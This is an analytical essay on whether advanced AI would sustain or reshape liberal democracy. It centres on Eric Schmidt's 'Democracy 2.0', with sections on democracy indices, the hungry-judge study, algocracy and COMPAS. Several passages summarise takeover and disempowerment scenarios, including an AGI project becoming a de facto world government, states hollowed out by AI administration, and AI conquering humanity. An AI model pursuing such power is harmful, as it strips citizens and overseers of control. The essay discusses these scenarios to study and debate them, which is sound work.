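# Democracy 2.0: Whether Advanced AI Would Sustain or Reshape Liberal Political Order

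## What the liberal order is, and what it would mean for AI to change it

The liberal order, more commonly called liberal democracy, is a form of government in which voters choose their rulers in competitive elections. Individual rights, the rule of law, independent courts, a free press and private property limit what those rulers may do. Some writers expect advances in artificial intelligence (AI) to make such governments work better. Others expect elections to continue but voters to lose influence, either because AI impairs their judgment or because governments no longer need their work and taxes.

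### The parts of the order

A liberal order requires both competitive elections and limits on what the winners can do. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes electoral from liberal democracy. It comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores the world's political systems with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. The report counts a country as an electoral democracy when its elections are free, fair and recurring, all adults can vote, parties can form and compete, and speech, media and civil society are free enough to give challengers a reasonable chance. Elected officials must also hold power "de facto", in practice as well as on paper, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. A liberal democracy meets all these conditions, and its legislature and courts also check the executive while the law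 protects everyone's civil liberties equally. Without those checks, a majority that won a fair election could then jail its critics.

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has no separate component for private property and markets, but they belong in the definition because they make it easier to oppose a government. People who live on wages from a private employer, or on their own customers or savings, can do so without losing their income, and newspapers, unions and parties can raise money that no minister controls.

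The liberal order at issue here is domestic, but the phrase can also refer to the alliances, trade rules and organisations that the United States and its allies built after 1945. The two senses are easy to confuse when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, contrasts "our current liberal order" with a "new world order", the title of a book in which H.G. Wells outlined a path to world peace. Schmidt's essay, like most of the debate around it, deals with presidents, judges and legislators within a country.

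### Democratic decline before generative AI

The liberal order was losing ground well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) to a mass public. Nord and colleagues count 45 liberal democracies in 2009 and 31 in 2025, while the number of merely electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. They take this rise as a sign that courts, rights and checks on the executive are eroding in established democracies. Since 2012, more countries have been moving towards autocracy than towards democracy. The number moving towards autocracy peaked at 50 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and stood at 44 in 2025.

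At the end of 2025, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 7 percent of its people lived in liberal democracies, down from 17 percent in 2005. The country counts are uncertain because some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

Other measures show a similar decline. The American organisation Freedom House rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, and its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) lists 54 countries that got worse during the year and 35 that got better. Only 21 percent of people now live in countries that it rates Free, down from 46 percent two decades ago. Yet the number of Free countries has barely changed, from 87 in 2005 to 88 now, and 76 of the original 87 have stayed Free throughout. Most of the fall in the share of people must therefore come from a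 few very populous countries leaving the group. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), the newest of the global surveys, records declines in the credibility of elections, the effectiveness of legislatures, freedom of expression and access to justice. Arete News' *Democratic decline is raising risks of conflict, global report warns* (2026) reports 11 consecutive years of democratic decline.

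Generative AI therefore cannot have started the decline. Freedom House blames coups, armed conflicts, elected leaders who attack their own institutions, and harsher repression by authoritarian governments. Older forms of AI may still have contributed, since recommendation algorithms selected what people saw on social media throughout the 2010s. Newer systems may now be speeding up or slowing the decline, but the global indices cannot separate their effect from that of other causes.

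The United States shows that some parts of a liberal order can weaken much more than others. Its score on V-Dem's index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. The score for legislative constraints on the executive dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year. The courts' score fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The election scores did not change, partly because V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure repeats their judgment of the 2024 vote. Freedom House lowered the country's score by three points to 81 out of 100 but still rates it Free.

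### AGI, and what AI can do in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ in how much ability they require. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people, where 100 percent means AGI.

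*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human thinking is not general. It also objects that "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as moving about. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the test-based approach leaves open whether a system need only perform well when prompted. Both objections matter for government. A system that only answers prompts can advise a minister, but a tax office without staff needs one that can complete a job by itself. A state with AGI but no capable robots would still need human police and soldiers.

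AI systems tested in 2024 and 2025 were strong on knowledge and very weak on long-term memory, but those results are a poor guide to today's systems. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, pursuing long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes government systems that help allocate public resources and increasingly inform the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. Methods for making these models do what their developers intend, and for detecting when they don't, remain imperfect.

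### Five possible outcomes

AI could change the form of a country's institutions, the power citizens hold through them, or both. Five terms describe the main combinations.

| Outcome | Institutions | Citizens' power |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Elections, courts and the press work much as they do now | About the same |
| Improved | The same institutions do their work better | The same or greater |
| Transformed | New institutions take over much of the work, for example assemblies that draw their members by lot | Citizens still rule, by other means |
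| Hollowed | Elections and courts continue but no longer decide much | Mostly gone |
| Replaced | Another ruler openly takes over, whether a dictator, a company or a system of algorithms | Gone |

From the outside, kept and hollowed look alike. Anyone who checks only that polling stations open on the right day will miss the difference.

Reformers sort the possibilities differently. In a chapter of the handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce, Helbing and colleagues propose to "repair" safeguards such as the rule of law, "revive" weakened practices such as public debate, and "upgrade" democracy with digital tools such as new voting methods. These categories are meant for people who want democracy to succeed, and none of them covers its failure.

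Predictions range from the liberal order surviving to its being replaced. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, allows that current governments may take AGI "in their stride", which would leave the order in place. It also describes how the order could be replaced. Whoever builds the first AGI decides whom it obeys. If that AGI soon leads to systems far more capable than any human, the project's governing board could gain such a large economic and military lead that it becomes a de facto world government, unless other states check it quickly. The note presents this as speculative. The argument depends on progress being fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, so no such lead would appear if competitors caught up within months.

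### A hard case

In a hypothetical country of ten million people, AI does nearly all the administration. Software agents assess taxes, issue building permits, assign hospital beds, plan police patrols and draft almost every bill. Ministers read the summaries and sign. Few people have paid work, and most adults live on a monthly state payment funded by taxes on the companies that own the AI. The country holds parliamentary elections every four years, and governments do lose them. Courts sometimes rule against ministers, and newspapers print what they like.

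An observer with a checklist of institutions would say this order has been preserved, because all of them still exist and function. A sceptic about democracy could agree for a different reason. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that free and regular elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of power and wealth, and that a democratic state is working normally when it fails to hold economic power to account. If voters never controlled the owners of factories, their failure to control the owners of AI is not a change in the political order.

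Somebody who judges governments by what they deliver might say the liberal order has improved, because permits arrive in minutes and payments come on time. Citizens may even be freer than before, since no employer can sack them for joining a protest, but the state can now stop their income instead. This is why private property matters to the definition of the liberal order. Once most incomes come from the treasury, private property does little to support that order, and anyone who takes that support seriously would call the order transformed at best, even if voters remain firmly in charge.

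The case for the hollowed outcome has the most literature behind it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a state in which AI has taken over administration, security and justice, and warn that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Citizens could no longer understand the government's decisions well enough to criticise them, and protest would lose its force against a state that can predict it and does not need the protesters' cooperation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar scenario set around 2049, in which elections take place but power has moved to the systems that generate policy recommendations. These systems are too opaque for anyone to contest what they recommend, even though nobody suppresses dissent.

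State payments add a further worry. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that lives on AI revenue to oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, whose rulers have less reason to look after people whose labour does not fund them. The comparison is suggestive but loose. Norway also exports a great deal of oil, yet it has one of the three highest scores in the world on V-Dem's index. But Norway was a working democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still earn wages and pay tax on them, unlike the citizens of the imagined state funded by AI.

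AI could even replace the liberal order. Suppose a single foreign company owns all the agents and can change their instructions without asking parliament. The country would have a ruler that nobody elected, and its parliament would have about as much authority as a town council.

Some of this disagreement is factual, and more detail would settle it. Suppose the administration has closed half the rural hospitals, and a party wins an election by promising to reopen them. In one version, the new ministers change the agents' instructions, the agents draw up new budgets, and the hospitals open within a year. In another, the agents forecast ruinous costs, no official knows enough to check the forecast, and the hospitals stay shut through three changes of government. The constitution is the same in both versions. Voters still decide in the first, but in the second elected officials lack power in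 practice, and the country may not count even as an electoral democracy under V-Dem's "de facto" condition.

A harder disagreement would remain even if people agreed on all the facts. Ministers who reopen the hospitals might be obeying the voters only out of habit. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once ordinary people contribute little in taxes or work, a government loses less by taking their power away. One person could fairly call the country's order improved because of how it works now, while another could think it already lost because of how long that will last. An index such as V-Dem's would not settle the disagreement, because its experts score what happened in a given year and would record the loss only after it came.

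### The Digitalist Papers

Schmidt's essay, "Democracy 2.0", appeared in *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection that put such questions to people from several professions. It came out on 24 September 2024, weeks before the American presidential election, with 12 essays by 19 authors (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). The editors modelled the collection on the Federalist Papers, the 85 essays in which Hamilton, Madison and Jay argued for ratifying the United States Constitution (Brynjolfsson, Pentland and colleagues, 2024). They asked each contributor how AI has changed the world for democratic institutions, and what vision and strategy should follow (Stanford HAI, 2024).

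Hamilton and his co-authors argued for a shared cause, but these contributors did not. Brynjolfsson (2024), in *American democracy is soul-searching*, says that they did not see one another's essays before publication and that the conflicts are deliberate. Three of their answers conflict directly. Schmidt expects AGI to bring an improved version of the existing order. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig thinks AI will strike at weaknesses that American democracy already has, including polarisation and politicians' dependence on private money. The Stanford economist John Cochrane trusts free competition to deal with any ill effects, as it did in earlier technological revolutions, and regards AI regulation as the real danger to democracy.

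Brynjolfsson says every essay in the volume starts from the conviction that democracy and AI can and should work well together, so its range of opinion excludes the view that they are incompatible. Several authors also had ties to the industry: Sarah Friar and Laura Bisesto worked at OpenAI, James Manyika worked at Google, and Schmidt had run Google. The series did not take up the economics of an AI-driven upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution until the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). That subject bears directly on a country whose citizens live on state payments.

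## Schmidt's argument that AI will improve the existing order

Schmidt expects AI to make the institutions of liberal democracy work better but rejects the idea that it should run them. He calls the people who hold that idea techno-optimists, and the more utopian of them want AGI agents to replace human policymakers altogether. Schmidt compares them to the socialist planners of the 1940s, such as the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who wanted to run an economy "as if it were one factory". Those planners proved fallible, and he thinks an AI planner would fail too, mainly because citizens would not accept its rule.

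He names no living techno-optimist, but the dispute is current. In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would eventually hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in certain circumstances should. Executives at other AI companies objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called government by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*.

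### The argument in five steps

Schmidt does not number his premises, but they fit together like this:

1. Human government is biased and slow.
2. AI can help officials make better, fairer and faster decisions.
3. Many political decisions weigh competing values, and more information will not settle them. A government is legitimate only if people make such decisions, in an open process that includes citizens.
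4. Whether to use AI in government, and for what, is a human choice.
5. Therefore AGI may bring an improved version of the liberal order instead of a new order.

Schmidt argues that governments should bring in AI because human government has faults, but should not let it rule, because government needs legitimacy. This assumes that governments can stop there. Rivalry or public impatience could push them further, into algocracy, or rule by algorithms, even if Schmidt is right about everything else. He claims only that AGI "may" improve the existing order.

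### What he proposes

Schmidt's example for the executive branch is a president who must decide whether to order a retaliatory missile strike. Today the president's advisers would gather hurried memos from their departments. With AI, the White House could summarise every incoming intelligence report, search old diplomatic cables and public sources, and make a recommendation. Officials could run a war game thousands of times instead of once or twice, or question a "Putin chatbot" built from the Russian president's statements and actions. Schmidt also suggests more routine uses, such as having AI agents take many of the calls to the American tax service, which answered less than a third of those it received during the 2022 tax season.

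In court, AI would collect rulings from similar cases and point out patterns of bias that judges cannot see in themselves. Judges could choose which precedents the system relies on. Schmidt would let AI handle some traffic violations and other minor cases, though judges and juries would keep the final say. He wants outsiders to be able to audit the models, and admits that AI companies may find this hard to accept.

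AI would help legislators draft bills, find conflicts with existing law and sort letters from constituents. It could also estimate a tax's economic effects and the public's reaction. Schmidt thinks such a forecast would have helped President Emmanuel Macron in 2018, before a planned carbon tax set off the Yellow Vests protests in France.

He attaches three safeguards to all this:

- Humans have the final say in the core functions of the state and answer for the results. Citizens can appeal against decisions that officials made with AI's help.
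- Officials can explain and justify decisions in critical areas, which means they need enough technical knowledge to understand what the AI produced.
- Strict rules protect privacy and prevent discrimination. Schmidt gives China's social credit system as a warning, and adds that the United States is not immune to the appeal of mass surveillance.

American agencies began using AI before these safeguards were in place. HKS Student Policy Review's *The Silent Algorithm* cites a 2025 federal inventory of more than 3,600 uses of AI in 57 agencies, more than twice the previous year's number.

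### Judges before lunch

As evidence that physical limits distort human decisions, Schmidt states that "judges are less lenient right before lunchtime". The claim comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, who analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. Judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, almost none just before a meal break, and about 65 percent again after the break. The researchers concluded that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to refuse.

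This conclusion holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) explains why the two were probably related. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and found that the judges usually heard prisoners without a lawyer at the end of a session. These prisoners made up about a third of all cases and succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger's team replied that the effect remained when they took lawyers into account, but did not report whether it had shrunk.

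The psychologist Andreas Glöckner showed that the same pattern could appear without any fatigue. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average, and refusals took 5.2. A judge with six minutes left before lunch can therefore fit in a typical refusal but not a typical favourable ruling, and may save the longer case for the afternoon. Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, with a judge who never tired but would not start a case that would overrun the session. Favourable rulings still became much rarer towards the end of the session. The explanation requires only that judges can guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of its file.

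Another psychologist, Daniel Lakens, finds the effect too large to believe. He writes that if hunger impaired people that much, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

Chatziathanasiou concludes that there is no "hungry judge" effect. That goes slightly too far, since Glöckner's simulation shows only what could have produced the pattern, and fatigue may still have a smaller effect. But Schmidt presents the finding as settled, although critics had seriously undermined it years before he wrote. Chatziathanasiou points out that if Israel had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem.

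Schmidt does not need this example, because there is better evidence of judicial bias. Chatziathanasiou considers the research robust on how ideology affects top courts, especially the US Supreme Court. But ideology is much harder to correct than hunger, because a judge who reads the constitution in a conservative or liberal way does not regard that as an error, and a program that "corrected" it would be taking a side. The same doubt applies to Schmidt's complaint that politicians spent billions on counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and paid little attention to pandemics. They may have misjudged the risks, but they were probably also responding to their voters' fears.

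### Whether AI would decide better

AI most plausibly improves government where the work is routine and there are too few staff. Brazil's courts have used AI for more than five years, and Schneier on Security's *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* reports that the federal supreme court's backlog fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 33 years. But lawyers also use AI, and the number of new cases has grown by nearly 40 percent in five years, so some of the time that AI saves the courts is spent on the extra lawsuits. That isn't necessarily bad, since suing the government is one way for citizens to hold it to account.

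Fairness is harder to establish than speed. Schmidt concedes that algorithms can be biased and mentions the criticism of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He answers that engineers can retrain a biased model on better data, but this requires somebody to notice the bias and people to agree on what a fair result would be. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, makes a more basic objection to AI judges. She denies that AI can judge, though she grants that it can summarise evidence, state the law and offer an opinion like a judge. Her argument counts more against Schmidt's automated traffic courts than against his main proposal, in which AI only advises.

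Advice can do harm too. In the missile example, the memos that reach the president today come from departments that know different things and may disagree. One recommendation from one system is quicker to read, but it could hide that disagreement when the president most needs to hear it. Given a forecast of public anger, a government could drop the unpopular tax, as Schmidt hopes, or keep it and prepare the police. Kulveit and colleagues fear the second response when they describe a state that can predict protest.

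### Competing values and public acceptance

Schmidt's main argument against the techno-optimists is that, like people who want government by experts, they mistake political decisions for technical problems with a correct answer. He accepts that some decisions are technical and sees no point in consulting the public on each of them. But many others are compromises between values, and for these he thinks the process matters as much as the result, so even an AI that perfectly simulated citizens' preferences would not be enough.

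In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Virginia Eubanks argues that people form their preferences in the course of governing, so there is no finished set of preferences for a computer to simulate. Officials also reshape a policy as they carry it out. Her objection applies to part of Schmidt's programme, since he wants AI to help governments "aggregate citizen preferences". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that much writing about how AI could improve democracy rests on strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works.

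Schmidt also weakens his argument by using "legitimate" in two senses. Sometimes he means that citizens who are used to democracy will not accept rule by AI, which is a prediction that could turn out false. At other times he means that such a government would not deserve acceptance, because democracy exists partly to give people a sense of equality and power over their lives.

The prediction has become shakier since he made it. In 2024 Schmidt cited surveys in which people considered AI more effective than human systems but less trustworthy. A year later, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, he and Andrew Sorota, the head of research at his private office, cited three rounds of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Each round found that people thought AI chatbots could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Saying this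 in a survey is very different from being willing to give up the vote. Still, if the finding is right, public distrust will do less to prevent algocracy than Schmidt's original essay assumed. He can still argue that algocracy would be wrong, but that gives him no reason to expect that people will refuse it.

### Whether the safeguards would work

*Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, an October 2025 essay by Sorota that Schmidt did not sign, contains some of the best criticism of Schmidt's safeguards. It describes how officials lose the final say without anyone taking it from them. An agency with a backlog and a tight budget adopts an algorithm. Its recommendation becomes the default and later the rule. The official in charge becomes "an impotent clerk who seldom overrides the machine", partly because the agency discourages exceptions and partly because the clerk no longer remembers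 how to decide alone. Chatziathanasiou reports that warning people about a machine's limits has had only a very limited effect on over-reliance.

Sorota is just as doubtful about explanations, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Schmidt can partly answer this with the right to appeal, but an appeal does little if the reviewer consults the same system and defers to it again. One way to check for this deference would be to count how often reviewers overturn the AI's recommendation and assess whether they were right to do so.

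Schmidt's more recent forecasts make the problem worse. In *Democracy 2.0* he expects AI to assist officials more often than replace them. By October 2026, according to *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026), he thought AI could eliminate thousands of jobs held by "glue people", employees who spend their days coordinating others. He was talking about companies, but ministries also employ many such people. If governments dismissed them, few officials might know enough to contradict the AI, as in the imagined country where nobody could check the forecast that kept the hospitals shut.

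### Whether using AI is a choice

Schmidt wrote in 2024 that "AI systems do not act on their own," and so humans decide whether government uses them. The first claim no longer holds up well, now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. The second is literally true, since somebody has to buy the software and connect it to the tax records, but the more important question is whether governments can realistically refuse to use AI.

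Schmidt has since given reasons why governments may often feel unable to wait until their explanations and audits are ready. *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025) argues that America will stay ahead only if it competes on all fronts. The print version, *How the U.S. Can Lead*, adds that AGI could shift the global balance of power. In an interview with Norway's sovereign wealth fund, summarised in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), he warned that companies and states unable to adapt to the speed of AI will end up on the sidelines of history.

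The pressure to adopt AI is uneven, however. Armies have rivals, and Schmidt notes that the military has led the way in adopting AI. Courts and tax offices do not compete with their foreign counterparts in the same way, so the claim that AI is a choice holds up fairly well for the civilian institutions that most of his proposals concern. Even there, outsiders can push institutions to adopt AI, as Brazil's lawyers do by filing more cases than clerks could handle without it.

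Parties have less freedom than courts to forgo AI, because a party that falls behind can lose the next election. A Schneier on Security essay on American campaign spending concludes that AI is fast becoming an essential political tool, although candidates say little about how they use it. Politicians who won with these tools have little reason to restrict them once in office.

Companies add to the difficulty because they make many of the choices before any government does. Kornbluh, who used to run the US National AI Office, points out in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026) that a handful of firms control the chips, cloud services, models and apps, and asks whom they answer to. Neff argues in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025) that AI naturally tends towards centralisation. Schneier is more hopeful in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026) and sees real examples of AI helping legislators,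 courts and citizens, but he thinks that whether AI strengthens people's control over their lives depends mostly on the economic system around it. Schmidt's "we" includes voters, ministers and the owners of AI companies, who have unequal influence over the choice.

### Improved or transformed

Schmidt calls the outcome an improvement, but he also writes that democracy "must evolve" to survive this century. He expects AI to "radically transform" how governments make every decision, and says it could change what it means to be a politician or a citizen. Stanford HAI summarises his essay as a blunt argument that the American government must change how it is organised.

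Most of Schmidt's proposals would improve existing institutions without replacing them. Congress would use AI to draft bills, and judges would read AI summaries of precedents. His plans for public participation could go further. He argues that democratic legitimacy has rested on deliberation and mass participation, and that large countries have struggled to combine them. Citizens' assemblies deliberate well but involve a few hundred people at most. AI could run hundreds of town halls at once across a country, find common ground among the comments and give each citizen a chatbot to argue with. He cites Taiwan's use of the online platform Polis as an early example.

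The town halls would transform the existing order only if their results bound Congress. If Congress could ignore the results, the town halls would be an elaborate form of consultation that improves the order. Schmidt writes of "new forms of lawmaking" but never says whether the results would be binding. His slogan fits either version, so it leaves unclear how much of the present constitution would survive.

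### How Schmidt's views have changed

Long before Schmidt wrote about AGI, when he was Google's executive chairman, he and Jared Cohen warned in *The Dark Side of the Digital Revolution* that digital technology gives dictators powerful new tools to suppress dissent. He could also be very optimistic. Double Aspect's *Platonic Guardians 2.0?* (2015) criticises a "thoroughly upbeat" essay in which he thought the web could be kept free from coercion and conformity.

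*Genesis*, the book Schmidt wrote with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and the late Henry Kissinger, came out in the same year as *Democracy 2.0* but is much darker. One chapter begins with the Aztecs, whose emperor seems to have mistaken the Spanish conquistadors for gods. He took their advice, became their hostage and lost his empire. The chapter then considers whether AI might conquer humanity in turn. Schmidt discussed the book in a February 2025 interview on American public radio, which Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises. He imagined giving an AI a constitution and letting it govern as a philosopher king, the wise absolute ruler of ancient political thought. He prefers democracy to this plan, which he said fails because somebody has to write the constitution and because people would revolt against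 a perfect computer that told them what to do.

In the same interview, Schmidt also worried about human rulers. He said a demagogue could use AI to "promise everything to everyone" with messages written for each voter. He was proud to see technology executives on stage at President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, but concerned that business might overstep its role: "I would like our country to be run by our political leadership." *Democracy 2.0* had mentioned the influence of technology companies mainly as something that populists might exploit.

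By November 2025 Schmidt's tone was more urgent. He and Sorota wrote their essay after Albania announced that an AI system would award public contracts, and they argued that algocracy becomes more appealing every month that democracies stay dysfunctional. They also blamed algorithms built around business models that profit from conflict. Schmidt wanted the same outcome as in 2024, but he now gave democracies a limited time to reach it. His main concern had also shifted from a few utopian technologists to frustrated voters and governments that might welcome rule by AI.

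In May 2026, Sorota and Josh Hendler published an essay without Schmidt in *MIT Technology Review* on a subject that *Democracy 2.0* had barely touched. According to StartupNiti's *MIT Technology Review AI could reshape US democracy via personal agents*, they argue that AI is becoming the main way Americans form political beliefs, which gives the companies that control the models influence over what the public thinks.

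Schmidt is a billionaire technology investor, and his 2024 essay asks the American government to spend more on data and software and to adopt AI faster, which would profit companies like those he has run and backed. Self-interest does not make his argument wrong, and the audits he demands would cost the same companies money. But it may help explain why he writes so much about how officials should use AI and so little about who should own it. It may also influence his view of public distrust. In 2024 he blamed that distrust on opaque systems that nobody could hold to account. By November 2026, as TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* reports, he was complaining that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits".

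## Legitimacy when AI makes public decisions

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. If software estimates what the state owes her and an official then decides, the AI only advises. If the software sets the payment but she can ask a person to reconsider it, the AI decides subject to appeal. If nobody can overturn the result, the AI's decision is final. The last two cases are delegation, and a government that delegated most of its decisions to AI would be an algocracy.

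In *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like*, Tagiew (2020) traces the word "algocracy" to A. Aneesh, who introduced it in 2006. Tagiew treats algocracy as an addition to existing forms of government, because an algorithm's goals come from people, whether a dictator or an electorate. If so, the legitimacy of a decision made by an algorithm depends partly on who set the algorithm's goals and who can change them, and the use of an algorithm is not enough to show that the decision was illegitimate.

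In practice, the lines between recommending and deciding, and between appealable and final decisions, are unclear. An official who approves 200 AI recommendations a day is hardly deciding anything. A decision with a right of appeal is nearly final for a tenant who cannot pay the rent while she waits six months for a hearing.

### Where AI enters government

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) distinguishes three levels at which AI can enter government: individual decisions, the structure of agencies, and democratic input.

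Earlier research on single decisions recommended full automation only for tasks that are clear, repeatable and fairly simple. AGI could also handle cases that need judgment, and Bullock and his co-authors expect governments to give it most of these by default, because it would be cheaper and better than officials. Blame would then be harder to assign, because a ministry can discipline an official who wrongly refuses a payment but cannot punish software. The ministry can still answer for its AI as it does for its staff. But if many agencies use the same model, one flaw could produce the same wrong decision in all of them before any local supervisor notices.

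Automation also reduces an agency's need for officials who meet the public and moves decisions to a central system, which risks leaving very few people in control of what the whole agency does. It can even shape the agency's priorities without anyone intending it. The American tax service uses software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for the software to check. Bullock and colleagues cite this as one reason these claimants face so many audits, which disproportionately affect Black single mothers.

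AI could provide democratic input on citizens' behalf through "digital twins", each a model of one person that expresses that person's political preferences. The three authors think it reasonable for a twin to represent someone who lacks the time or knowledge to take part, if the twin is right in 99 percent of cases. Elected representatives might then supervise the system instead of speaking for constituents. The authors worry that the system might not do what people want, that the twins might be inaccurate, and that citizens might lose some dignity by handing over their part in self-government.

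Even 99 percent accuracy may be too low. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but if every error moved a vote from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's 2024 popular-vote margin of about one and a half. Voting errors are also harder to fix than a wrong benefit payment, because citizens use elections to correct a government's other mistakes.

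### A perfect predictor of preferences

Now suppose a system predicts without error what every citizen would want on every question after learning the facts and thinking them over, and enacts the result without a parliament or an election. Isaac Asimov imagined something close to this in his 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer questions a single voter and works out the election result from the answers.

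The case for calling this government legitimate is that it acts on what citizens want, which elections only attempt to do. Voters today choose between a few parties every few years, often knowing little about their plans. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent government but no basic right to a share of power. He has also defended "enlightened preference voting", in which citizens vote and take a short test of political knowledge, and statisticians estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. The perfect predictor would replace that estimate with the exact result.

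The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that only a political system's results can justify it. He judges results by whether they are just, and citizens might on reflection want to persecute a minority, so he would accept the predictor only if there were limits on what it could enact.

The opposing case starts from the need for actual consent. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. A. John Simmons, following John Locke, holds that a state has authority only over people who have actually agreed to it. But he also concludes that hardly any existing state meets this condition, so his argument gives no reason to prefer a parliament to an AI that predicts what citizens would agree to.

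In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund objects to rule by experts with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks that political power needs a justification every reasonable point of view can accept, and that superior knowledge does not provide one because reasonable people will disagree about who has it.

Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever they live under a power they cannot control, even if it treats them well, as a kind master might treat a slave. Citizens therefore need ways to challenge their government's decisions. A defender of the predictor could answer that it is nothing like a master, since it has no wishes of its own and can only carry out the citizens' wishes.

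That answer works only if citizens can tell that it is true, and they can't, because no one can observe what a person would have wanted after more thought. If she objects to a new law, the system's operators can always reply that she would support it if she understood it better. John Danaher's article "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) makes a related argument, that opaque algorithms can leave people unable to understand or take part in public decisions even when the decisions are good.

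Even perfect knowledge of citizens' preferences would not settle what to enact. Suppose one third of citizens rank hospitals above schools and schools above tax cuts. Another third prefer schools, then tax cuts, then hospitals, and the rest prefer tax cuts, then hospitals, then schools. Majorities then prefer hospitals to schools, schools to tax cuts, and tax cuts to hospitals, so each option loses to another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of apparently modest conditions. Somebody must choose which condition to give up. An AI that predicts preferences can't derive that choice from citizens' preferences about rules, because it would need a rule to combine those as well.

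Its defenders also face a problem, because the system has to abolish itself if most citizens would, on reflection, rather make their own laws.

Estlund's and Pettit's objections are strongest against a predictor that nobody can remove. They would lose much of their force if citizens voted every four years on whether to keep it, courts could strike down its laws, and the state employed enough people to govern without it. The liberal order would then be transformed but not replaced. It would be replaced if those powers were missing, even if every citizen got the policies they wanted.

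### COMPAS: advice that defendants could not inspect

COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, only advises judges, who still pass the sentence. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that it had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. They found that it predicted reoffending correctly about 65 percent of the time, roughly as well as volunteers without legal training who read a short description of each defendant.

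In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated almost 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with under 24 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the program, replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

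A simplified example shows how both could be right. Two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 in the first group and 400 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the program flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40 percent of the 500 people who would not reoffend. In the second, it flags 240 reoffenders and 160 others, so it wrongly flags about 27 percent of the 600 who would not reoffend. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect test cannot be fair in all these ways at once when the groups reoffend at different rates.

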